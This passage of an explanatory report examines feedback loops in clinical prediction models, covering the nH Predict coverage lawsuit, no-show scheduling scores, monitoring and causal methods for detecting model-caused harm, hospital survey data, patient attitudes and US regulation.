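These percentages show that many refusals were wrong, but not how many. Out of every 100 refusals, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. Nobody reviewed the other 82, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17 to 99. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure below 95. But illness or confusion may stop some patients from appealing, and those patients may need the care most.

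The same problem affects a much-repeated figure from a lawsuit that families filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports their allegation that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, the 90% comes from about two denials in every thousand, and it measures payment decisions rather than the model's forecasts. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

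### What the lawsuit can settle

In February 2025, a judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the families' claims but let two claims about the insurance contract proceed, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Under the contract documents, clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families argue that UnitedHealth broke that promise by using nH Predict.

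In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict model works, what the company wanted from it and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth called the claim that nH Predict decides coverage a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later. The court also ruled that the company need not produce the model's data, rules or source code, because they were not relevant to the contract claims.

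In May the court set new deadlines in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), including one in September for the families' expert evidence on whether the case can become a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance. After the summer, the court had not yet decided whether to certify the class or ruled on how UnitedHealth used the model.

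The families could win without proving that any forecast was wrong, because a company can break a promise about who decides even if the decision is correct. If doctors formally made each decision but followed the forecast, the families could lose even though the model had shortened stays.

### Comparing life support with length of stay

The two settings differ in how well the evidence supports each of the three conditions for a harmful loop:

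| | Withdrawal of life support | Length-of-stay forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the forecast change what staff do? | Yes, a poor prognosis is the usual reason for withdrawal | Former staff and internal documents suggest so; the company denies that the model decides coverage |
| Does the action make the outcome more likely? | Yes for death, but nobody knows how many patients would otherwise have recovered | Probably, unless the patient pays or wins an appeal; nobody has published the size of the effect |
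| Does the outcome return as evidence? | Yes, in doctors' experience and in research data | Unknown, because the company has not disclosed what is in the database |

A forecast of death comes true only if the patient dies, but a forecast of a 17-day stay can come true because the patient recovered or because the insurer stopped paying. A match between predicted and actual stays therefore doesn't show whether patients were ready to leave.

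Researchers could reconstruct some of the missing outcomes more fully than others. When life support has been withdrawn, they can only set limits on how many patients would otherwise have had a good outcome. In Pittsburgh, 26% of patients had a recorded good outcome. Elmer and colleagues calculate that this would rise to 86% if every uncertain death counted as a possible recovery. That range is too wide to guide treatment.

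People who leave a nursing home early are usually still alive, so researchers could find out whether they fell, returned to hospital or died in the following months. Researchers could compare these people with similar patients in traditional Medicare, whose nursing homes face no such target. That comparison would need each patient's forecast, the date payment stopped and the date the patient left. UnitedHealth and its clients may hold those records, but naviHealth has published no study of how well its forecasts match what happens to patients.

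## What monitoring of the whole decision chain must measure

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville runs a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked the monthly ratio of actual readmissions to those the model expected. This ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of their data. They point out that the hospital could have been preventing more readmissions, or the model could have been getting worse at predicting them.

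The ratio can't settle the question because it compares only the score with the outcome and leaves out what staff did in between. AUC has the same limitation, since a model can rank patients better while harming them.

Checking more often does not solve this. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose models that update continuously as new results arrive. Such a model would adapt sooner when patients' risk changes for outside reasons. But if late slots cause no-shows, the updates would also build those no-shows into its predictions sooner, and the gap between predicted and observed rates could close before anyone noticed it. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that a model in use can change its own data and say this needs more research.

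### A record for each step

To tell these explanations apart, a clinic has to record what happened to each patient between the score and the outcome:

| Step | What to record | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Every score, with its time, inputs and model version | A new version or a new group of patients looks like a change in behaviour |
| Display | Which staff saw the score, and when | The clinic credits or blames a score that nobody saw |
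| Action | What staff did, who did it, and why if they departed from the rule | Staff ignore the score, or apply it only to some patients |
| Slot | Dates offered and chosen, lead time, double-booking | High scores lead to worse slots, or a patient's own preference looks like routing |
| Messages | Calls, texts and letters sent, delivered and answered | A letter to an old address counts as unreliability |
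| Visit | Arrival time, minutes waited, minutes with the clinician | Patients who come to shared slots wait longer or get less time |
| Result | Attended, cancelled (when and by whom), turned away, left unseen or never came, with the reason | The clinic's own failures enter the data as no-shows |
| Next step | New date, discharge or no further contact | The no-show rate falls because patients have dropped out |
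| Later health | Emergency visits, admissions and deaths over a fixed period | Attendance improves while patients get sicker |
| Retraining | Which records went into which version | The model learns from outcomes it helped to cause |

A second Vanderbilt model, which predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts, shows why a clinic should record whom it scores. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 that number jumped, and its monthly median was 136 from then on. Davis and colleagues traced the jump to the hospital's decision to use the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the number was still only 22.

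Monitoring must record the time of each score because, as the New York log suggests, moving an appointment can raise the score. An analyst who has only the last score might then conclude that staff moved the appointment because the patient was high-risk.

Monitoring must sort appointment outcomes into more than two categories. Suppose that of 100 patients with high scores, 62 see the doctor, 20 never come, the clinic cancels the visits of 10, 5 leave after a long wait, and the receptionist turns away 3 who arrive late. If the booking system counts everyone the doctor did not see as a no-show, the recorded no-show rate is 38% instead of 20%. A model that had predicted 38% for these patients would then look perfectly calibrated.

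Staff can also influence the outcome itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, warn that a hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom a model has rated high-risk. The readmission would then partly reflect the doctors' trust in the score. They also note that patients may join or leave a hospital system because of how it uses a model, which would change who is in the data.

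### How many patients a fair comparison needs

Even a complete record cannot show what would have happened in another slot, so the clinic also needs a comparison group.

In the earlier example of a worthless score, the clinic gave 7-day slots to patients with low scores and 45-day slots to those with high scores. To test this rule, it could randomly choose half of the patients with high scores to get 7-day slots and keep the other half at 45 days. If lead time has the full effect that the MRI curve suggests, 4.9% of the patients with 7-day slots and 18.8% of those with 45-day slots will miss their appointments.

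With no-show rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | No-show rates | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All 7-day slots against all 45-day slots | 4.9% and 18.8% | about 80 |
| Half 7-day and half 45-day slots, by lottery, against all 45-day slots | 11.9% and 18.8% | about 420 |
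| A much weaker effect of lead time | 17% and 20% | about 2,600 |
| The same weak effect, when staff follow the rule only half the time | 17% and 18.5% | about 10,200 |

The lottery in the second row creates a true held-back comparison group. It needs more patients, but it can also test the score itself if the clinic holds back low-score patients too. In the held-back group, high-score and low-score patients would both miss 11.9% of visits, so the AUC would be 0.50, compared with 0.67 among the other patients. The clinic could then see that its routing had produced all of the model's apparent skill.

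An effect that is hard to detect can still matter. If a rule raises the no-show rate from 17% to 20% among 10,000 patients, it causes 300 extra missed visits.

Drawing lots makes the groups similar on average, but the comparison also assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. If the held-back patients take early dates that other patients would have had, those patients wait longer and the gap looks too large. Staff may also remember a held-back patient's earlier score and use it to route them, which makes the gap look too small.

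A clinic could randomise whether staff see a patient's score instead of which patients get a slot. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, suggest doing this before anyone has trained a model. A coin toss decides whether each case gets a prediction, and a difference in outcomes between the two groups shows that predictions change results. This measures the whole effect of showing a score, including when staff ignore it, while a lottery for slots measures only the effect of the slot.

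Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives much smaller groups, about 42 for the large gap and 1,290 for the small one. At these sizes a typical result only just reaches significance, so a study that small would miss a real effect about half the time. They also assume that outcomes arrive promptly, that the records are reliable and that the effect is similar for everyone. The first assumption is false for a 45-day slot, because the clinic waits more than six weeks for each result.

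### Comparisons without a lottery

If the clinic gives worse slots to everyone with a score of 20% or more, it can compare patients just above and just below that threshold. Patients at 19% and 21% should be nearly alike except for their slots. If 19% of the lower-scoring patients and 33% of the higher-scoring patients miss their visits, the difference in risk explains about 2 points of the 14-point gap, and the slots probably explain the other 12.

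This comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at 20% and nobody adjusts scores to get around the rule. It fails if the clinic also starts phoning patients at 20%, or if a scheduler tries different dates until a patient's score drops to 19%. An unusually large number of patients just below the threshold would suggest that schedulers are doing this. The comparison also provides little evidence about patients at 60%. If 5% of patients fall into each narrow band, a service with 5,000 patients has 250 on each side, which is enough to detect a large effect. The service would need about 52,000 patients to detect a rise from 17% to 20%.

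A staggered rollout compares clinics that have adopted a rule with clinics still waiting to adopt it. Suppose no-shows rise from 15% to 19% in the clinics that start in spring and from 15% to 17% in those that wait. If all the clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the rule accounts for two of the four percentage points in the spring clinics. That assumption is doubtful if managers start with the clinics that had the worst year, because some of those would have improved anyway. Their improvement could hide harm from the rule. Choosing the order by lot reduces this risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends trials that randomise whole units or hospitals, but warns that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

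The easiest comparison is between patients with similar scores who got different slots. Among patients with scores of 20–30%, for example, a few may get an early date because someone else cancelled. The clinic can compare them with the rest if chance alone decided who got the early dates. But people who can accept an appointment at short notice may have more flexible jobs, and they might have kept a later appointment too. If staff followed the rule so strictly that everyone in the band got a late slot, the clinic cannot make this comparison.

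These methods can show that a slot causes no-shows. To find out whether those no-shows are also changing the model, a clinic can retrain it twice, once on all the new records and once on only the held-back patients' records. In the worthless-score example, a model trained on the other patients' records would predict 4.9% for one group and 18.8% for the other, while a model trained on the held-back patients' records would predict 11.9% for both. The clinic should test both models on held-back patients whose records it did not use for training.

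The clinic must choose the held-back group at random and make it large enough to limit the effect of chance. With 100 held-back patients at a given score, chance alone could move an 11.9% no-show rate by about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points for 1,000 patients. Unless these patients are new to the clinic, earlier routing can still affect them, since someone who waited an hour last year may be less willing to come this year.

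### Held-back records for the next model

A held-back group can provide training data as well as a test. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large it should be. If N is the number of patients and n is the number held back, then:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm per patient when staff have no score, and k₂(n) is the average harm per patient when staff use a score trained on data from n patients whose staff had none. Harm can be anything the service wants to avoid, such as cases of an illness. Withholding the score for more patients denies them its benefit, but it makes the next score better for everyone else.

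One example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can use a score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Retraining the score on those women's records would make it underestimate the danger. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method puts the best size for the held-back group at 10,271, or about 2.6%, and another puts it at 13,313. The expected number of cases is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little.

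The calculation uses synthetic data based on published figures. It also seems to contain a slip, because it multiplies the risk for women taking aspirin by 0.37, the share of cases that aspirin prevents, instead of by 0.63, the share that remains. The result is better read as an illustration than as a recommendation for maternity services.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that if risk keeps changing over time, the total loss from inaccurate scores grows in proportion to the number of patients, N, unless the service holds some of them back. With held-back groups and frequent enough updates, it grows only as N to the power of two thirds, so 1,000 times as many patients would lead to about 100 times the loss instead of 1,000 times.

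Doctors usually leave patients untreated because their scores are low or because they look well, so patients who had a score but got no treatment can't substitute for a held-back group.

In the pre-eclampsia example, the service would not calculate scores for held-back women. To detect a feedback loop, a clinic should calculate the scores but hide them from staff, so it can later compare patients with the same score.

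### Predicting what would happen in each slot

Another approach is prediction under intervention, in which the model gives a separate forecast for each possible action, as in the radiotherapy example. The actions need exact definitions. If "late slot" sometimes means a 20-day wait and sometimes a 60-day wait, the forecast for it is hard to interpret.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* lists three statistical methods for this: G-computation, inverse probability weighting and marginal structural models. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, half of whom have their own transport, and staff tend to give late slots to those without it:

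| | Early slot | Late slot |
|---|---|---|
| Own transport | 20 of 400 missed (5%) | 10 of 100 missed (10%) |
| No transport | 15 of 100 missed (15%) | 120 of 400 missed (30%) |
| All patients | 35 of 500 missed (7%) | 130 of 500 missed (26%) |

G-computation estimates that a late slot adds 10 percentage points to the no-show rate, compared with the 19-point difference in the bottom row. It does this by estimating the rate if every patient got the same kind of slot. Half the patients have transport and half do not, so the rate would be the average of 5% and 15% with early slots, which is 10%, and the average of 10% and 30% with late ones, which is 20%.

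Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by giving some patients more weight. One in five patients with transport got a late slot, so each patient who did counts five times. Four in five patients without transport got one, so each of those counts 1.25 times. In the late slots, the 10 no-shows with transport count as 50 and the 120 without transport count as 150, for a weighted total of 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

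Marginal structural models extend this weighting to a series of decisions. That would suit no-shows, where each missed visit can affect the next slot.

All three methods fail if the clinic did not record whether patients had transport. They also become unreliable if almost nobody in a group got one kind of slot. If only one in 100 patients with transport had a late slot, each patient with a late slot would count 100 times, and a single no-show could change the result.

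*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that, under reasonable conditions, forecasts of this kind do not need retraining. But attendance could still change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new bus route, and the model would then need updating.

### Alarms that allow for what staff did

Causal monitoring applies similar corrections while a model is in use. Feng and colleagues give the example of doctors who see a readmission score and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. As with the phone calls in Boston, appointments that prevent readmissions would make the warnings look less accurate than they are.

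They compare three standards a hospital could monitor:

- The model's yes-or-no predictions are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough in each chosen group of patients.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any group.

For each standard, the hospital keeps a running total of how far the results fall short of it, and an alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. Each of the three standards can be checked using ordinary records or by randomising patients between treatments, which makes six procedures. Only the first two standards need the weighting described above.

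Feng and colleagues tested these procedures in 12 simulated scenarios in which patients' risk suddenly rose. A simple monitor that ignored the doctors' actions raised the alarm fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen when doctors began using it. In some other scenarios, it was among the slowest. Checking for extreme predictions worked best throughout, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones.

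They conclude that using ordinary records is reasonable in their example. Using these records makes monitoring much easier, but it assumes that they include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. A scheduler who knows that a patient has just lost a job, for example, may choose a different slot without recording why. The simulations did not test what happens when the assumption is false.

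*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studied a simpler method, which follows only the patients who got no extra treatment. It can give valid alarms about calibration if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded details, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The second is that any difference between the untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time.

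For no-shows, this would mean following patients in ordinary slots. Suppose schedulers give these slots to the high-score patients they trust most, who miss 15% of visits, when high-score patients as a whole would miss 20%. If the 5-point difference stays the same, a rise from 15% to 18% still means that the whole group's risk has risen. But if schedulers also become more selective, the recorded rate could stay at 15% even though the group's risk has risen. In the simulations, when doctors began relying more on an unrecorded factor just as patients' risk changed, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

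Doctors' strong trust in a model can also delay an alarm. When the simulated doctors treated nearly everyone above a threshold, few high-risk patients remained in the monitored group, so changes that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect. Retraining delayed alarms too, because the updated model adapted to the change. Feng and colleagues see retraining as a way to extend a model's useful life, which makes sense if the change came from outside the model, but retraining would hide the evidence if the model was causing the change. Feng and colleagues also advise using different patients for monitoring and for updating.

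These methods test whether forecasts are accurate but don't measure whether acting on them helps patients. To measure that, the clinic has to compare patients whose staff use the model with patients whose staff do not.

Fybish and Susnjak list another method, CB-PDD, which is meant to identify whether a model or an outside factor caused a change in the data. An alarm from such a method would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show whether patients were better or worse off.

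### Limits on the effect of an untested model

A clinic that has run one trial may not be able to run another each time it updates the model. It can still work out the best and worst results consistent with the first trial.

Suppose a trial of an old model included 1,000 patients, and the new model would give 800 of them the same slots. Of those 800, 120 missed their visits. The new model would move the other 200 from early slots to late ones, where nobody has observed them. The overall no-show rate under the new model would be 12% if none of the 200 missed their visits and 32% if all of them did. If 40 of the 200 missed their early visits in the trial, and a later date never makes anyone more likely to come, the rate would be at least 16%.

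Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow such ranges by using which predictions were correct. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that people trust a more accurate model more. They assume this trust helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong. They can also assume that when the model raises no alert, people act as they would without it. Data from the earlier trial can show that one of these assumptions is false, but cannot prove it true.

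One test of the method used simulated decisions based on a real trial of risk scores for judges setting bail. The outcome was a score between 0 and 1, higher when the defendant appeared in court and lower when bail was required. For one new model, the true value was 0.728 and the method gave a range of 0.616 to 0.737, a third as wide as the range from an earlier method.

The method can also work without a trial, using only data from before anyone used a model. The range was 0.624 to 0.764 for a model that flagged about 28% of defendants, and 0.349 to 0.803 for one that flagged about 80%. The old data provide less information about a model's effects when the model would change what people do more often.

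The method doesn't fit no-shows well, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a prediction cannot change the true label. That is reasonable for a tumour, which is malignant or benign whatever the model predicts, but a predicted no-show can lead to a late slot that causes the patient to miss the visit. The assumption that correct predictions do no harm also fails, because a clinic might correctly predict that a patient will miss a visit and then make attending even harder.

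### Ethics, cost and small clinics

An ethical objection to withholding scores from some patients is that they lose the model's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a held-back group, everyone gets a less accurate score after each update. They accept that this does not justify a held-back group where going without a score would be unacceptable for even a single patient. They find such a group easier to defend where the illness is minor and existing care works well.

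For no-shows, the objection to exempting some patients from the model's routing depends on what the clinic does with the score. If high scores lead to worse slots, exempting high-scoring patients can only help them, although some patients with low scores may lose an early date. If high scores lead to phone calls, exempting patients takes away help. But a clinic that can't phone everyone above its threshold could choose whom to call by lottery. It would make just as many calls, and the patients above the threshold who weren't called would form a comparison group.

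Monitoring costs less than the long table of measurements suggests. Booking systems usually hold the dates already, and many clinics record when patients arrive. The reasons for no-shows are harder to collect, but staff could phone a random sample of 50 patients a month. In the clinic data that Samorani and colleagues studied, schedules cost 14% more without individual predictions, so scheduling a tenth of sessions without them would add about 1.4% to scheduling costs.

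Small clinics have more difficulty finding enough patients. A clinic with 1,000 high-score patients a year could enrol two groups of 80 in about two months, but would need more than five years to enrol the two groups of 2,600 needed to detect the smaller effect. If it held back only a tenth of these patients, it would need almost 14,000 in total to detect that effect. A small service also has to hold back a larger share of its patients for training data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that, under one common assumption about how models learn, the best number to hold back grows with the square root of the number of patients. If so, a service with 4,000 patients would need to hold back about a quarter of them.

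Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could monitor models together through the networks they already use to share health records. The clinics would need the same definition of a no-show and similar booking rules. If patients in a shared slot waited ten minutes at one clinic and an hour at another, the combined average would not describe either clinic.

Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that using a model may be inappropriate if its effects are too small to detect and too costly or unethical to test, unless some other method can detect them. That seems too strict for reminder calls, which are unlikely to do much harm, but it is a good reason not to use such a model to give people worse appointment slots.

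When staff ignore the score, any effect of using it is harder to detect. The clinic should still compare the original groups with every patient included, because the patients for whom staff followed the rule may differ from the rest. It should also record how often staff followed the rule. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, this information can help explain why a model appears to become less accurate.

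The clinic could also randomise a prompt to staff instead of the slot itself (an encouragement design). Suppose a message suggesting an early date raises the share of patients who get one from 20% to 60%, and the no-show rate falls from 16% to 12%. The message changed the slots of 40% of patients and lowered the no-show rate by 4 percentage points, so an early slot lowered those patients' no-show risk by about 10 points (4 ÷ 0.4). This estimate holds only if the message affects attendance solely through the slot and doesn't, for instance, also prompt the scheduler to phone the patient.

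### When to pause a use or block a retraining

Davis and colleagues found little guidance on when a fall in performance should lead a hospital to pause a model. They also warn that a statistically significant change may be too small to matter to patients. A clinic therefore has to choose its own limits, preferably before it starts using the score. For a no-show model, they might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
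|---|---|
| High-score patients miss at least 3 percentage points more visits than similar held-back patients, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Stop giving them worse slots, but keep reminders and other help |
| The planned comparison is complete but cannot rule out a 3-point increase | Do not extend the rule to other clinics |
| High-score patients lose their place or get no new date more often than similar held-back patients | Pause discharges for missed visits and contact the patients affected |
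| A patient comes to serious harm after a delay that the score may have caused | Pause the rule in that service until staff have reviewed the case |
| The slot or the staff action is missing from more than 5% of high-score patients' records | Block retraining |
| Models trained on all records and on held-back records differ by more than 3 points for high-score patients, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Block the model trained on all records |

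These numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A clinic that wrongly pauses a double-booking rule loses some efficiency, but if a hospital wrongly pauses a sepsis warning, patients may die. A hospital should therefore never switch off a sepsis warning because of a fall in apparent accuracy until someone has checked how often staff acted on the warning and what happened to those patients.

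Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a clinic tests a harmless rule on new patients every month at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Feng and colleagues set the alarm limits so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 10%.

Blocking a retraining also has a drawback, because the old model gets less accurate as patients and services change. In a simulation by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, costs rose over time when nobody updated the score, but they rose much faster when developers updated it on outcomes it had influenced. A clinic that blocks a retraining should set a deadline for collecting enough held-back records to train a replacement. If it can't meet the deadline, it can stop using the score to assign slots and later train the next model on appointments that the score did not influence.

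## What hospitals check, what patients think and what the rules require

Every year the American Hospital Association, a trade body, asks US hospitals what they use predictive models for and whether they test them. The answers are the best national data on how hospitals check their models, but they include almost nothing about what happens to patients when staff act on a model's score.

### Nearly half of US hospitals use models for scheduling

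Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the survey for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer in 2024, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. By a rough calculation, that is a third of all hospitals in 2023 and nearly half in 2024.

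Not all of these hospitals predict missed appointments. The questionnaire's examples of scheduling are "predicting no-shows or block utilization", and block utilization is how fully surgeons use the operating time reserved for them. A hospital that sends extra reminders to patients with high no-show scores also gives the same answer as one that double-books them.

The association also asked whether hospitals had tested their models on their own data:

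| Share of hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few after introducing them | not asked | 79% |

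Another 18% did not know whether anyone monitored their models, although the association had sent the questions to the person who knew most about each hospital's computer systems. Hospitals in a larger system were more likely than independent ones to monitor all or most of their models (62% versus 38%).

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. They found that 61% of hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Comparing that 61% with the 82% for 2024 would overstate how quickly testing spread, because Nong's figures seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that basis, accuracy testing rose from 63% to 71% between 2023 and 2024.

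Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models. Most hospitals get their models from their health records supplier, and these models most need local testing. For example, Epic's no-show scores were too low for endoscopy patients in San Francisco and mostly too high in New York.

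### What the questions leave out

A hospital can truthfully report that it tests every model for accuracy and bias without knowing how any of them affects patients. If the clinic with the worthless score had checked the score's AUC after using it to route patients, it would have found 0.67 and recorded the accuracy check as done.

The question about monitoring comes closer, but in 2024 it did not specify what hospitals should monitor. The American Hospital Association (2026) has since reworded it to cover monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact". Because all three share a single item, a hospital that recalculates the AUC once a year gives the same answer as one that runs a randomised trial. Hospitals also answer for all their models together, so a hospital that monitors nine clinical models but ignores its no-show model can say that it monitors most of them.

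Nong worries more about scheduling and billing models than clinical ones. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), she says that quality-improvement staff, lawyers and the fear of being sued already protect patients from bad clinical models, but that operational models such as those for scheduling and billing have few of these safeguards. Her example is a double-booked patient who gets only five minutes with the doctor and might then avoid care. She presents this as a risk and has not measured it. She had earlier interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, and only four described considering equity when they chose and oversaw models. At some centres, one person made the decisions.

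Researchers study the effects of clinical models more often. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles, published between 2010 and the start of 2024, on 56 models that hospitals or clinics had put to use. None predicted missed appointments. Researchers had assessed the impact of 38 of the models (68%) in some way.

That share is less reassuring than it sounds because the review counts a wide range of studies as impact assessments. Eleven were retrospective, eight compared results before and after the model was introduced, and four looked at user satisfaction. Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic randomised trials, which test models in routine care, but still conclude that the assessments generally showed the models could improve care. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence for that conclusion, as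 the no-show programmes in San Francisco and England illustrate. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish failures.

Only seven of the 56 models (13%) had been updated. If hospitals rarely retrain their models, the loop in which a model learns from outcomes it caused may be less common than the simulations suggest. The review can't establish this, because some articles may have appeared too soon after launch to report an update, and suppliers can retrain commercial models without publishing anything. Even without retraining, a patient's no-show count and managers' trust in the model could keep a loop going. Four of the seven updates were recalibrations, the step that removed the last sign of harm in the ECMO example.

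### Patients are warier of no-show scores than of stroke scores

*How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care*, a paper from 2024, reports a survey of 1,488 US adults from November and December 2021. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) gives the share who were fairly or very comfortable with each use of prediction:

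| What the model predicts | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Stroke in an emergency | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | 36.6% |
| Whether the patient will pay the bill | 21.6% |

The other 63.4% were not all opposed to no-show prediction, since the researchers counted "somewhat comfortable" as uncomfortable. People may also have changed their minds since 2021. The survey asked about the prediction but did not compare the ways a clinic might use it, so we don't know how many would accept a score that led to a phone call but object to one that led to a shared slot.

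People who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with both administrative uses (odds ratio 0.48). If 20% of other patients were comfortable with both, about 11% of this group would be. They were also less comfortable with the transplant model, but not with the models for stroke, sepsis or colon cancer, possibly because a transplant model, like a no-show score, can determine who gets something scarce.

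The paper describes another way mistrust could damage a model. Patients who have faced discrimination are more likely to withhold information, and the resulting gaps in their records make models work less well for them. A patient at a clinic that uses a no-show model might choose not to mention an unreliable car or an unstable job, and the scheduler would then see several missed visits and no explanation.

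Discomfort with no-show scores gives hospitals a reason to tell patients about them, though it does not show that the scores do harm. The case for telling patients is stronger because people who found their health system's privacy policies clear were more comfortable with both kinds of model.

### Why US rules mostly miss scheduling

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The same paper explains that the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, excludes software for managing health care unless the FDA considers it likely to have serious health consequences. A sepsis model may therefore need FDA approval, while a hospital can start using a no-show model without seeking approval.

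In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in everyday use. The request concerned only devices and imposed no requirements.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule the health department issued under it in 2024 requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their "patient care decision support tools" use features such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This requirement, in effect since May 2025, covers tools that support clinical decisions. The department explained that it does not cover uses such as patient scheduling when they are unrelated to those decisions. The general ban on discrimination still applies to scheduling, but the rule does not specifically require hospitals to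 examine a tool that only fills appointment slots.

Another federal rule does cover scheduling models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a requirement for developers of certified health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. Nong welcomed it partly because it applies to clinical and administrative tools alike. The information shows hospitals how a supplier built a model, but the supplier cannot know that a particular clinic books high-scoring patients six weeks out. The requirement may change, because the department has since proposed revising its certification rules. Health IT Answers' *What’s Happening at the ASTP/ONC* (2026) lists the proposal, known as HTI-5.

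Hospitals can also volunteer for scrutiny. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible use of AI. Its standards include monitoring safety performance, according to HIT Consultant. UCSF also acted voluntarily when it refused to overbook patients based on their scores.

### Should patients be able to sue?

According to The Regulatory Review, Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski of Case Western Reserve University identified a gap in the law. Neither Section 1557 nor Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older ban on discrimination by recipients of federal money, lets patients sue over unintentional discrimination. The two professors propose that Congress change both laws so that patients could sue the hospital or the software company over a tool's unequal effects.

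Patients who brought such a lawsuit would not have to prove a feedback loop. If a clinic's overbooking made Black patients wait longer, as in the data that Samorani and colleagues studied, those patients could use the difference in waiting times as evidence, whether or not the waiting led to more missed visits. The court might also order the hospital to hand over its scores and booking records, which researchers have rarely been able to compare.

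Hoffman and Podgurski acknowledge that changing Title VI would allow lawsuits far beyond health care, so they suggest that Congress could change only Section 1557.

A patient who waits an hour in a shared slot doesn't know that they are there because of a score, and can't detect a difference between groups from their own records. Neither law protects people for having a low income, although The Regulatory Review's example of double-booking concerns low-income patients. Low-income patients would have to show that the harm also fell unequally by race, disability or another protected characteristic. If a loop harmed high-scoring patients of every race equally, the proposed change would not help them.

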